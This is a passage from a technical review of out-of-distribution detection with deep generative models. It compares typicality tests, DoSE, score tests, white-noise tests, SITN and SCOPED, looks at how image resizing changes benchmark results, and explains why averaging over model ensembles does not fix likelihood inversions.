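In one experiment, they trained the autoregressive model PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST while also penalising high likelihoods for MNIST digits. The AUROC rose from 9.7% to 100%, while the average log-likelihood of clothing changed only from −1,550 to −1,562. The architecture can therefore represent a model that fits clothing nearly as well and gives digits lower likelihoods, although ordinary training did not produce one. The result doesn't show whether this would work for OOD data absent from training.

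This account also justifies the typicality test differently. If a model wrongly gives some OOD inputs very high likelihoods, those likelihoods will be far from the training average, and a two-sided test will detect them. The test can then help correct for a known kind of model error, even if the typical set has no special role. This fits the earlier finding that the test works better when its centre is computed from real training data instead of the model's own samples.

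The entropy explanation described earlier, from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021), is partly compatible with the estimation-error account. If the true distributions do not overlap, the low entropy of the OOD data can produce an inversion only under an imperfect model.

### Typical in which respect?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (July 2025), Li, Lu and colleagues extend the criticism of density to typicality. They argue that typicality has very similar problems because it depends on which feature of the data one examines. For example, the centre of a high-dimensional standard Gaussian looks highly atypical if one examines its length, but typical if one examines the average of its coordinates, which is close to zero for almost all samples.

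The vector of 3,072 ones mentioned earlier gives the opposite result. Its length is typical, but its average is 1, about 55 standard deviations from zero. Most points on the sphere of radius √d have an average close to zero. Li, Lu and colleagues say that a point on this sphere looks highly atypical by its average, but that is true of only some points. Their main argument still holds, because length and average give conflicting results for both the centre and the vector of ones.

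The formal definition of the typical set gives a reason to use length, since length determines a Gaussian's log-density. Li, Lu and colleagues reply that this brings back the density p(x), which depends on the coordinates.

They also argue that a detector needs the right level of detail. In their example, the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and breeds are equally common within each species, a model of individual breeds gives each dog breed a probability of 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20. The plain likelihood therefore ranks every dog as more OOD than every cat, which is useless for finding other animals. Typicality removes this bias because −log p is 7.6 nats for dogs and 3.0 for cats, and both are 2.3 nats from the entropy of 5.3. However, an unfamiliar animal with a −log p of 5.3 would look more typical than any dog or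 cat.

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity is the probability that an input is OOD given what it looks like, which depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x). A model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In one of their examples, in-distribution data follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and OOD data a Gaussian centred at 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct model gives an AUROC of about 86%. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it fit the data terribly but raises the AUROC to 92%, because inputs with lower density under the model then have a higher ratio. This example concerns plain density, and their case against typicality is conceptual, not experimental.

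### What a failed likelihood test shows about the model

Wang and colleagues argue that a model can fail a likelihood test and still describe its training distribution well, since high density and high probability mass can occur in different places. They support this with a much simpler model than a neural network, a single multivariate Gaussian fitted directly to the pixels. The table compares the AUROC of the Gaussian's plain likelihood with that of neural autoregressive models. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

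| Trained on → tested on | Gaussian | Autoregressive network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 77% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 2% | 16% |
| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | 72% | 82% |
| CelebA→SVHN | 3% | 15% |
| TinyImageNet→CIFAR-10 | 11% | 28% |
| TinyImageNet→SVHN | 0% | 5% |

Both kinds of model fail on the same four pairs and succeed on the same two, so the failures do not require anything specific to deep networks. Wang and colleagues found that a different test using the same models separated many of these datasets. The models therefore contain information about unfamiliar data that the likelihood alone does not capture.

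This evidence does not refute the estimation-error account. A single Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, so its high density on house numbers could also be an error. Finding a useful signal elsewhere in a model also doesn't show that the model's density is correct.

In their other experiment, Wang and colleagues treated a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, generated 80,000 images from it, and trained two new models on those images. They then made outliers by setting half of the VAE's hidden variables to zero, which moves an image towards the dense centre of the Gaussian. These outliers had *higher* likelihoods under the VAE than normal samples did, so an accurate model should also give them higher likelihoods. PixelCNN++ did, but an energy-based model, which learns an unnormalised density, gave the two groups heavily overlapping likelihoods. Assigning low likelihood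 to outliers therefore does not always indicate a good model. Wang and colleagues conclude that density estimates far from the training data are unreliable and that it is uncertain whether real outliers should have high likelihoods.

This experiment and the Glow experiment of Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath both use a generative model as the true data distribution, so the OOD images have positive density under it by construction. The experiments show what can happen when distributions overlap, but not whether the real distributions of photographs and house numbers overlap.

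### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Part of the dispute is about what "out-of-distribution" should mean. Barkley and colleagues (October 2025) define OOD points as those that are not typical. By that definition, the random vectors of +1 and −1 are in-distribution, and a test that accepts them is correct. If OOD is defined by where an input came from, the same test has failed completely. The right definition depends on what the detector is for, and experiments cannot settle it. The same is true of whether a detector's results should depend on the choice of coordinates, and whether an unfamiliar breed of dog should count as OOD.

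Whether the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 gives high density to house numbers is a factual question, but Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath concede that their assumption of no overlap is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh doubt this assumption because even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make the density positive everywhere. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that no change of coordinates can give positive density to an input that had zero density.

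However, noise can give an image positive density without giving it high density. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a house number differs by 0.1 in every pixel value from the closest image that CIFAR-10's source could produce. The noise alone would then make its density roughly 150,000 nats lower than that of a normal noisy photograph. But the 2018 Glow gave house numbers a higher density than photographs, by about 3,300 bits. Noise can make the distributions overlap, but it cannot explain this result, so the estimation-error account is more convincing on this point.

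## Can typicality be made to work on single inputs?

With a single input, the typicality test has only one log-likelihood and cannot average over several. Researchers have tried to fix this by taking more measurements from the same model.

### Several statistics at once

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed a method known as DoSE, which measures how common an input's statistics are among the training data. It computes several statistics T₁, T₂, … for every training input and fits a smooth one-dimensional density qⱼ to the values of each. The fit uses *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bump at every observed value and adds the bumps up. The OOD score of a new input is

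S(x) = −Σ log qⱼ(Tⱼ(x))

Using a density instead of a distance helps even if the log-likelihood is the only statistic. In the earlier mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, the typicality test would rank an input whose −log p equals the entropy as the most normal. DoSE would flag it, because no training input has a similar value.

Most of the benefit should come from the additional statistics. For a Glow model, DoSE uses the log-likelihood and the two terms that sum to it, the Gaussian term and the stretching term. If an OOD image has a Gaussian term 300 nats below normal and a stretching term 300 nats above normal, its log-likelihood is normal, but both terms are unusual. For a VAE, DoSE uses five statistics, including the reconstruction term and the KL term of the lower bound.

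This explains why the typicality test failed earlier to tell CelebA faces from CIFAR-10 photographs. Morningstar and colleagues plotted the two terms against each other for a Glow trained on CelebA, and the datasets separated easily. The AUROC for CelebA→CIFAR-10 rose from 63.4% with the typicality test to 86.1% with DoSE. A second version of DoSE, which models the statistics jointly with a one-class support vector machine, reached 94.9%. For CIFAR-10→SVHN, the AUROC rose from 87.0% to 97.3% with the first version. For CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100, it stayed at about 57% with both.

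DoSE may be detecting something other than image content. With the CelebA model, the second version separated faces from their mirror images with an AUROC of 98.5%. A mirrored face is still an ordinary face, so the statistics probably respond to fine details of how the images were photographed or processed.

Other groups obtained smaller gains. DoSE scored 80.2% on CIFAR-10→SVHN with Bomatter and colleagues' flow-matching model, barely more than the typicality test's 79.0%. DoSE's three original statistics scored 78.2% on the same pair with a Glow model trained by Bergamin and colleagues, less than the 86.2% of the typicality test alone. On FashionMNIST→MNIST, however, they scored 95.7%, compared with 69.9% for the typicality test.

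Bergamin and colleagues wanted a second statistic that works for any differentiable model, since DoSE's terms exist only for particular families. They chose the *score test*, which the statistician C. R. Rao introduced in 1948. Let g be the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the model's parameters, meaning the direction and strength with which this one input would pull the parameters if training continued. The statistic is

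gᵀ I⁻¹ g

where I is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ. A deep network has too many parameters for the full matrix, so they kept only its diagonal. The statistic then adds up the squared gradient for each parameter, divided by its usual size on the training data. An input that the model explains well should not pull hard on the parameters.

Each test produces a p-value, and Fisher's method combines the two as −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂). If the tests are independent and the input is in-distribution, this number follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. For example, p-values of 2% and 3% combine to a p-value of about 0.5%. Independence looked reasonable because the correlation between the two statistics was −0.014 on held-out clothing images.

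To show that the tests complement each other, Bergamin and colleagues used a standard Gaussian model whose only parameter is its centre. An input at the centre has a gradient of zero, so only the typicality test detects it. For the opposite case, they drew two inputs from a Gaussian restricted to positive coordinates. Their lengths are typical, but their gradients add up instead of partly cancelling, so only the score test detects them. This second case needs a batch, because with one input the score statistic in this model is ‖x‖² and both tests depend only on the input's length. Any benefit from combining the tests on single inputs must therefore come from the much richer gradients of deep models.

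Combining typicality with the score test improved detection, but unevenly. With a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for single MNIST digits was 83.1% for typicality, 88.2% for the score test and 93.7% for the combination. With models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the combination beat the better single test for three of the five models, by at most four percentage points. When CIFAR-100 replaced SVHN, the AUROC never exceeded 59%.

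The choice of training run mattered about as much as the choice of test. Two Glow models trained on FashionMNIST with different optimisers reached nearly the same test likelihood, 3.04 and 3.02 bits per dimension, but the typicality test scored 48.1% with one and 69.9% with the other. A developer comparing the two models by likelihood would therefore have little reason to choose the better detector.

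Bergamin and colleagues also tried correcting for multiple testing. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, and for any target share of false alarms below 20%, the procedure flagged only five images, all of them in-distribution.

### Leftover structure inside one input

A high-dimensional input contains thousands of numbers, which can themselves serve as a sample. Wang and colleagues treat an image as a sequence of values and predict each one from those before it. If the predictions are right for in-distribution images, the prediction errors, or *residuals*, of such an image form an uncorrelated sequence, called *white noise*. The predictions should miss some of the structure in an unfamiliar image, so its residuals will be correlated.

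The test measures this with the Box–Pierce statistic

Q = d Σ ρ̂ₗ²

where ρ̂ₗ is the correlation between residuals that are l places apart, and the sum covers L chosen distances. Suppose L = 10 and d = 3,072. If the residuals are independent Gaussian noise, Q averages about 10 and exceeds 23 only 1% of the time. A single leftover correlation of 0.1 adds about 31. High dimension therefore makes the test more sensitive, for the same reason that a larger sample would.

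The white-noise test detects the earlier vector that repeats one pair of numbers, because its values two places apart are perfectly correlated. The test also requires less accuracy from the model, because only the average of each prediction has to be accurate, not the whole density. Wang and colleagues did use some knowledge about images, counting only correlations between pixels in the same column because most other distances in the sequence would add noise.

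Their most surprising results came from the single Gaussian described earlier, whose plain likelihood failed on SVHN. With linear predictions from that Gaussian, the white-noise test reached an AUROC of 95% on CIFAR-10→SVHN, compared with 76% for a two-sided likelihood test. On TinyImageNet→SVHN, the two tests scored 99% and 81%. A deep autoregressive model did not always do better than the Gaussian. On TinyImageNet→SVHN, its white-noise test scored 62%, while its two-sided likelihood test scored 93%.

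Wang and colleagues interpret the Gaussian's success as evidence of a flaw in the benchmarks. A linear model cannot represent objects, so these datasets must differ in texture and other low-level statistics. They built a harder comparison between CIFAR-10 and the CIFAR-100 categories that have no counterpart in CIFAR-10. The white-noise test then scored 60% with the Gaussian and 58% with the autoregressive network. It reached 84% when they first subtracted a VAE's reconstruction from each image and tested what remained. On synthetic images that differed even less, the white-noise test no longer had a consistent advantage over the likelihood.

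*Signal in the Noise* (SITN), which Bomatter and colleagues published in May 2026, looks for leftover structure in a flow's noise space. A perfect flow maps each in-distribution input x to a sample z from a standard Gaussian. The coordinates of such a sample are independent, so a single z for a CIFAR-10-sized image amounts to 3,072 draws from the same bell curve. SITN checks two consequences:

1. The *Anderson–Darling statistic* sorts the coordinates and measures how far their distribution is from the bell curve. It is large if the coordinates have the wrong mean, spread or shape.
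2. The second statistic comes from the *power spectrum*, which splits z into regular waves of different frequencies and records the strength of each. For independent Gaussian draws, the standard deviation of these strengths is about equal to their mean, so the ratio of the two is close to 1. A repeating pattern concentrates the power in a few frequencies and raises the ratio.

SITN converts each statistic into a rank among held-out in-distribution inputs and takes the higher rank as the OOD score. If an input's first statistic exceeds 90% of the held-out values and its second exceeds 99%, its score is 0.99.

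These checks catch the earlier vectors of ones, or of random +1s and −1s, because their coordinates are far from Gaussian. Sorting the coordinates of a Gaussian sample would not change the first statistic, but the second would detect the resulting order.

The table gives the AUROC of four scores, all computed with the same flow-matching models.

| Trained on → tested on | Log-likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
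|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10→SVHN | 10.5% | 79.0% | 80.2% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10→CelebA | 49.6% | 42.1% | 43.2% | 67.1% |
| SVHN→CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 95.4% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| SVHN→CelebA | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| CelebA→CIFAR-10 | 72.8% | 68.8% | 71.7% | 91.0% |
| CelebA→SVHN | 17.9% | 65.6% | 77.6% | 98.6% |

SITN was best on five pairs and almost perfect on the sixth, although its 67.1% on CIFAR-10→CelebA is still weak. Bomatter and colleagues also distorted CIFAR-10 images in 19 ways, such as by adding fog, blur or noise. SITN averaged 85%, DoSE 78%, typicality 69% and the log-likelihood 59%. The largest gain was on JPEG compression, where SITN scored 97% and typicality 44%. DoSE was better at detecting reduced contrast (70% against 60%) and added Gaussian noise (100% against 91%).

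SITN also has a guaranteed upper bound on its false-alarm rate, but the bound is loose with realistic amounts of data. For a target rate of 1%, 5,000 held-out images and 95% confidence, the bound is only about 16%. In the experiments, the measured rate stayed close to the target.

The theory behind SITN applies to whole distributions. A flow maps in-distribution data to a Gaussian and any other distribution to something else, but it can still map a single OOD input to a point that looks like ordinary noise. Because the flow is invertible, every such point corresponds to some image. SITN's results, like those of the annulus method, also depend partly on which map the network learns, because two perfect flows can send the same image to different points.

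### Bias towards simple images

Bomatter and colleagues compared each score with the size of the image as a compressed PNG file, using only CIFAR-10 test images. The log-likelihood, typicality and DoSE all depended strongly on file size, but SITN did not. In the CIFAR-10→SVHN experiment, DoSE and typicality wrongly flagged some of the same plain CIFAR-10 images. Only SITN's highest-scoring images included any from SVHN.

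This pattern follows from what each method measures. DoSE's statistics are the log-likelihood and its two parts, so an in-distribution image with an extreme likelihood gets a high score. Bergamin and colleagues combine a typicality test, which has the same weakness, with a gradient of the same likelihood. The white-noise test uses a model's predictions but not the density it assigns. SITN doesn't use the density either, and it leaves out the stretching term that favoured house-number images in the 2018 Glow.

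SITN still has some trouble with simple images. The flow-matching network failed to turn large patches of constant colour into proper noise, so they remained visible in z. The Anderson–Darling statistic then flagged these images, including ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is the cause. These false alarms are milder than those typicality raises on the same kind of image, and they have a different cause.

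### Gradient and curvature in a diffusion model

SCOPED, which Barkley and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses derivatives of the log-density with respect to the input. Diffusion models learn the first derivative directly. The literature calls it the "score", but it is a gradient and not an OOD score. The statistic is

T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / κ(x)

where κ(x), the curvature, is minus the sum of the second derivatives of log p(x) over all coordinates. Under fairly general conditions, the numerator and denominator have the same average over samples from p, so Barkley and colleagues expect T to be close to 1 for typical inputs.

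For a standard Gaussian, the gradient of the log-density is −x and the curvature is d, so T(x) = ‖x‖²/d. This equals 1 on the Gaussian shell, but it carries the same information as the typicality statistic. The random vectors of +1 and −1 also have T = 1, so they pass this test too. For more complicated densities the two statistics can differ, because T describes the shape of the log-density around x rather than its value at x.

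In practice, T is not always near 1, even for in-distribution data. SCOPED therefore fits a kernel density estimate to the in-distribution values of T, as DoSE does with its statistics. It adds a little noise to the image, because the diffusion model is trained on noisy images. It computes T at two noise levels, one that preserves fine detail and one that preserves mainly coarse structure, and uses the higher of the two OOD scores. SCOPED estimates the curvature randomly, so the whole computation is equivalent to about four passes through the network. In the same comparison, computing a diffusion model's likelihood took 1,000 passes.

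SCOPED's AUROC was 81.4% for CIFAR-10→SVHN, 94.0% for CIFAR-10→CelebA and 92.5% for CelebA→CIFAR-10. Its average over nine dataset pairs was 89.2%, compared with 83.2% for typicality and 92.8% for DoSE. Barkley and colleagues copied the typicality and DoSE figures from earlier work with Glow models, so the comparison reflects differences between models as well as between scores. For CIFAR-10→CIFAR-100, SCOPED scored 47.7%, slightly worse than guessing. Choosing the best noise level for that pair would have raised this to 76.8%, but that choice requires OOD examples.

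The experiments also depart from the theory because Barkley and colleagues used one diffusion model, trained on CelebA, for every image comparison, even when the in-distribution data was CIFAR-10 or SVHN. When CIFAR-10 is in-distribution and CelebA is OOD, the detector must flag the faces the model was trained on. T then measures how an image relates to a model of faces, and the fitted density determines which values of T count as normal. The results show that T is a useful feature, but they are not evidence that it identifies the typical set of the in-distribution data.

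### Resizing can decide the result

Every comparison between CIFAR-10 and CelebA involves resizing. Heng and colleagues' result fell from 99.9% to 50.2% because they shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones.

There are several ways to shrink the larger images, so shrinking them does not settle the matter. Bergamin and colleagues kept the models fixed and changed only the interpolation method for CelebA. The table shows the AUROC for CIFAR-10→CelebA with one of their Glow models. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring pixels and gives soft images, while nearest-neighbour copies single pixels and gives sharp, jagged ones. Lanczos falls in between.

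| Interpolation | Log-likelihood | Typicality | Score test | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 53.4% | 39.3% | 65.6% | 54.0% |
| Lanczos | 75.6% | 62.2% | 78.7% | 74.2% |
| Nearest-neighbour | 93.6% | 88.8% | 92.9% | 93.9% |

Changing the interpolation matters more for typicality than any of the repairs above, and it can make results from different papers incomparable. Morningstar and colleagues reported 91.4% for the plain likelihood on this pair, a score that Bergamin and colleagues could approximate only with nearest-neighbour interpolation. DoSE's 97.6% on the same pair may therefore depend a good deal on the sharpness of the resized faces. DoSE scored 43.2% in Bomatter and colleagues' experiments.

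### A test on brain recordings

An August 2026 benchmark by Bomatter and Gouk avoids this problem by making OOD data from the in-distribution data itself. They trained a flow-matching model on two-second segments of electroencephalography (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from 19 scalp electrodes. They then altered the test segments to mimic technical mistakes, such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped electrodes. The table shows the AUROC for some of these alterations on a hospital dataset of more than 2,300 people.

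| Alteration | Log-likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at 125 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 36.9% | 55.9% | 55.6% | 94.7% |
| Sampling at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 14.3% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 98.9% |
| Two electrodes swapped | 60.7% | 52.1% | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Different reference electrode | 95.0% | 93.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Activity below 2 Hz filtered out | 47.5% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 60.4% |
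| Activity above 45 Hz filtered out | 46.1% | 50.7% | 50.5% | 82.2% |
| Activity above 15 Hz filtered out | 1.6% | 97.5% | 97.4% | 99.0% |

The likelihood problem appears here too. A higher sampling rate makes the model's input segments smoother. Smoother segments received higher likelihoods, and completely flat recordings received some of the highest. Typicality corrected the ranking for severe alterations but was close to chance for mild ones, because a small shift leaves most log-likelihoods within the normal range. SITN did much better on mild alterations.

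On a second dataset, from a South Korean hospital, DoSE did far better than typicality and sometimes slightly better than SITN. With half of the electrodes shuffled, DoSE scored 96.8%, SITN 95.6% and typicality 76.6%. DoSE's additional statistics clearly help on some data. Bomatter and Gouk are also two of SITN's three developers, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

Detection also helped a classifier that labels segments of the recordings as normal or abnormal. The classifier was right 80.5% of the time on unaltered data and 67.5% of the time when half of the segments had the wrong sampling rate. Using SITN to reject inputs, at a target false-alarm rate of 1%, brought accuracy on the remaining segments back to 80.7%. Rejecting inputs on which the classifier had low confidence brought it only to 69.3%.

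### Typicality of features

Typicality can also be tested in the *representation space* of a pretrained network, where each input is described by the list of numbers the network computes internally for it. *Trust The Typical* (February 2026) does this for inputs to language models. A good representation places inputs with similar meaning close together, whereas the likelihood of raw pixels mostly reflects texture. The objection of Le Lan and Dinh still applies because the method relies on a density, but the coordinates are now chosen deliberately rather than set by the file format.

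The simplest density for k features is a Gaussian. Its −log p depends on the input only through the squared *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the distance from the centre after rescaling the features to have equal spread and no correlation. A typicality test would flag squared distances far from their average of k in either direction, but the usual Mahalanobis test flags only large ones.

Bomatter and Gouk tested the one-sided version on the features of their EEG classifier, using the distance to the nearest class centre. It detected a changed reference electrode with an AUROC of 85.1%, but when they filtered out activity below 8 Hz, the AUROC fell to 28.5% on the first dataset and 15.3% on the second. The filtered segments were usually closer to a class centre than normal ones. Likelihood scores fail in the same way when out-of-distribution inputs receive higher likelihoods than normal ones.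 A two-sided test might have detected the filtering.

A two-sided test cannot recover information that the features have lost. When the filter removed all activity above 15 Hz, the Mahalanobis distance scored only 54.1% on the first dataset, while typicality on the raw recordings scored 97.5%. The classifier had probably learned to ignore much of that activity. Missing such a change is harmless if only the classifier uses the data, but not if a doctor or a second model also relies on the recording.

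## What is expected log-likelihood, and why does averaging over models not repair it?

The scores so far rely on one trained model, and some of its errors may be accidents of training, since the same network trained from different random starting parameters would make somewhat different errors. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato point out that many different models could plausibly have generated the same training data, while ordinary training keeps only one. Combining several networks is an established way to reduce classifiers' overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, so researchers tried the same with generative models.

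The *expected log-likelihood* of an input x is its average log-likelihood over the K models of an ensemble:

L(x) = (1/K) Σ log pₖ(x)

Here pₖ is the density of model k, and the OOD score is −L(x). L(x) averages over models for a single input, whereas the typicality test averages over M inputs under one model.

### Three quantities with similar names

One can also average the likelihoods first and take the logarithm afterwards:

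log p̄(x) = log [(1/K) Σ pₖ(x)]

If the models are samples from a posterior, p̄(x) estimates the *posterior predictive density*, the density that the whole ensemble gives to a new input. p̄ is a proper density because picking one of the K models at random and sampling from it produces inputs distributed according to p̄. Choi and colleagues distinguish the two averages using the statistician Sumio Watanabe's terms, Gibbs loss for the loss based on L(x) and Bayes loss for the one based on log p̄(x).

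The third quantity is E[log p(x | z)], the reconstruction term in a VAE's training objective. Writers on VAEs often call it the expected log-likelihood too, but it is an average over hidden variables z within one model. It measures how well the decoder reproduces x from values of z sampled from the encoder. It leaves out the KL term of the lower bound, so on its own it isn't an estimate of log p(x).

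Some papers confuse the mean log-likelihood with the mean likelihood. *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* (Glazunov and Zarras, 2022) reports results for a score labelled "Expected LL", but the formula it gives is the mean likelihood p̄(x). Taking the logarithm of that mean would not change how it ranks inputs, or its AUROC. Taking logarithms before averaging can change both, so the label and the formula describe different detectors. *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?* (2022) makes the reverse mistake by describing the mean of several negative log-likelihoods as an approximation to the predictive density.

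WAIC, which corrects for the variance of the log-likelihood across models, also has two versions. Choi and colleagues start from L(x), but statisticians usually start from log p̄(x), as Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013) do in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*.

### Averaging likelihoods rewards disagreement

The log of the mean likelihood is never below the expected log-likelihood. This is a case of *Jensen's inequality*, and it follows from the fact that log u ≤ u − 1 for every positive number u. Put u = pₖ(x)/p̄(x), which gives

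log pₖ(x) − log p̄(x) ≤ pₖ(x)/p̄(x) − 1

and average both sides over the K models. The left side becomes L(x) − log p̄(x). The ratios on the right average to 1, so the right side becomes zero. Hence L(x) ≤ log p̄(x), with equality only if all the models give x the same likelihood.

The size of the gap depends on how much the models disagree. Suppose that log pₖ(x) varies across models as a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The likelihood is then e^(m + sZ), where Z is a standard Gaussian number, and the average of e^(sZ) is e^(s²/2). So the mean likelihood is e^(m + s²/2), and

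log p̄(x) − L(x) = s²/2

*Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) gives the general version, in which the gap is half the variance, plus a sixth of the third cumulant (a measure of skewness), plus higher terms. The third and higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution.

Two inputs with the same expected log-likelihood can therefore have different mean likelihoods, with the higher mean going to the input the models disagree about. This is a problem for OOD detection if, as many researchers expect, models disagree more about unfamiliar inputs, because the disagreement raises the scores of inputs that should score lower. The table shows three inputs scored by three models, in nats.

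| Input | Log-likelihoods | L(x) | log p̄(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100, −100, −100 | −100 | −100.0 |
| B | −90, −100, −110 | −100 | −91.1 |
| C | −95, −105, −115 | −105 | −96.1 |

The expected log-likelihood ranks A and B as equal and C as the most OOD. The mean likelihood ranks A, on which the models agree perfectly, as the most OOD.

The formula s²/2 overstates the effect for small ensembles. With s = 10 it predicts a gap of 50 nats, but that figure depends on models whose log-likelihood is about 10 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one model in 10²³ is that extreme. For an ensemble of K models, log p̄(x) is at most the highest single-model log-likelihood and at least that value minus log K. With five models, the highest is on average 1.16s above the mean and log K is 1.6, so for s = 10 the expected gap is between 10 and 12 nats. In practice, the mean likelihood of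 an image is therefore close to its likelihood under the model that assigns it the highest likelihood.

Values of s this large are realistic for images. Vehtari and colleagues found in simulations that WAIC's correction becomes unreliable once the variance s² exceeds 0.4 for any data point. Bergamin and colleagues' two Glow models of clothing differed by 0.02 bits per dimension on average. Over 784 dimensions, that is about 11 nats per image, far too large a difference for the correction to be reliable.

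### What averaging removes

The expected log-likelihood avoids the reward for disagreement, but it has a more basic limitation. Write the log-likelihood that model k gives to x as

log pₖ(x) = t(x) + c(x) + eₖ(x)

where t(x) is the true log-density of the in-distribution data, c(x) is an error that all the models share, and eₖ(x) is the individual error of model k, which averages to zero over all the models that training could have produced. Averaging over the ensemble gives

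L(x) = t(x) + c(x) + (1/K) Σ eₖ(x)

If the individual errors are independent with standard deviation s, their average over K models has standard deviation s/√K. With five models, the standard deviation falls by 55%, and with 200 it falls by 93%. Averaging does not change the first two terms, however large the ensemble.

The likelihood problem lies in those two terms. If simple images have high density even under the true distribution, then t(x) is high for them. If their high density is an estimation error that every trained model makes, then c(x) is high. If images of house numbers have zero density under the true distribution, t(x) is minus infinity and the split no longer works, but we can still treat t(x) + c(x) as a single shared part, the average log-likelihood over all possible models. Averaging cannot change this sum, so the dispute over whether the true density or the model causes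 the problem makes no difference here.

The same conclusion follows without any assumption about errors. The difference in average L(x) between two datasets equals the mean of the differences under the K individual models. If house numbers have a higher average log-likelihood than photographs under all five models, they also have a higher average expected log-likelihood.

Averaging can make a wrong ranking more consistent. Suppose OOD inputs have log-likelihoods 10 nats higher on average than in-distribution inputs, and the shared part and each model's individual errors both vary between inputs with a standard deviation of 10 nats. One model then has an AUROC of 31%, an average of five has 26%, and an average of an unlimited number has 24%. The AUROC falls because averaging removes the individual errors, which had slightly scrambled the reversed ranking.

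### The 2018 ensemble test

Nalisnick and colleagues tested averaging in their 2018 paper because they thought the posterior predictive density might be better than the likelihood of a single model. Computing this density over all possible parameters is impractical for Glow, so they trained five Glow models on CIFAR-10, using different starting parameters to make the ensemble more diverse. They then averaged the five likelihoods of each image and compared the results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

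Even after averaging over models, images of house numbers had higher likelihoods than the photographs the models were trained on, and the gap was almost the same as with one model. For the single Glow model, the gap was about 3,300 bits (2,290 nats) per image.

This test used the mean likelihood p̄(x), not the expected log-likelihood, although later papers cite it as evidence against averaging in general. The mean likelihood was unlikely to close the gap. With five models, log p̄(x) is at most 1.6 nats below the highest of the five log-likelihoods, so it is low for a house-number image only if all five models give that image a low likelihood. The expected log-likelihood depends less on any one model, but its gap is the mean of the five individual gaps, so it would also fail if the five Glows behaved like the single Glow.

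Nalisnick and colleagues saw the result as support for their second-order approximation. For a constant-volume Glow, the approximation predicts the inversion from the pixel variances of the two datasets, regardless of the learned weights. If all the models assign higher likelihood to house numbers for that reason, their average does too.

### Where shared errors come from

The models in an ensemble usually have the same training data, architecture and objective, and differ only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training examples. Errors caused by what the models have in common appear in all of them. The reliance on neighbouring pixels that Kirichenko and colleagues found in flows is probably one such error, since training encourages it whatever the starting parameters.

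*Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) identifies another cause. VAEs and Glow usually assume that hidden variables follow a standard Gaussian, which has a single peak, but real datasets may not fit that shape. Every model built on this assumption has the same mismatch. The mismatch can only be part of the explanation, because PixelCNNs have no such hidden variables and still give house numbers high likelihood.

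The clearest demonstration comes from autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Yong, Pearce and Brintrup (2021), in *Bayesian Autoencoders*, scored images by the log-likelihood of the original given its reconstruction, averaged over an ensemble. A common formula for this, the Bernoulli likelihood, gives each pixel with brightness x and reconstructed brightness x̂ the value

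x log x̂ + (1 − x) log(1 − x̂)

Even when reconstruction is perfect, a pixel's log-likelihood depends on its intensity. It is 0 for a black pixel (x = 0) and −0.69 nats for a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5). An image in which half of the 784 pixels are mid-grey and the rest black cannot score above −272 nats, while an entirely black image can reach 0. Handwritten digits have mostly black backgrounds, so any autoencoder that reconstructs them well gives them high scores. Yong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.81 between an image's score and its proportion of black pixels.

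No choice of network weights removes this bias, so an ensemble should not remove it either. On FashionMNIST→MNIST, the AUROC was 23.0% with either one autoencoder or five. Replacing the Bernoulli formula with a Gaussian one, which depends only on the squared difference between x and x̂, raised the AUROC to about 98% in both cases. Across four dataset pairs and three likelihood formulas, going from one autoencoder to five never changed the AUROC by more than 1.2 percentage points.

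Yong and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10→SVHN, the pair in the 2018 test, do not support their suggestion that ensembles would not have failed there if the models had used a Gaussian likelihood. The Gaussian likelihood gave an AUROC of 3.8% with one autoencoder and 3.9% with five, far worse than the Bernoulli likelihood's 60%. They found that these autoencoders had learned to copy whatever image they received, including house numbers. This is a shared error too, and changing the likelihood exposed it without correcting it.

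Which errors the models share depends on how the ensemble is built. Training choices can matter a great deal. Bergamin and colleagues' two Glow models, for example, gave very different typicality results. An ensemble of different architectures should share fewer errors than five Glow models. But Glow, PixelCNN and the VAE all produced the same inversions on the two main dataset pairs in 2018, so averaging over them would not have removed the inversions. When architectures do give different results, as Kamkari and colleagues' flow and diffusion model did on Omniglot, the model with the larger gap in nats determines the ranking by expected log-likelihood, whether or not it is the better detector.

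### Typicality with an ensemble

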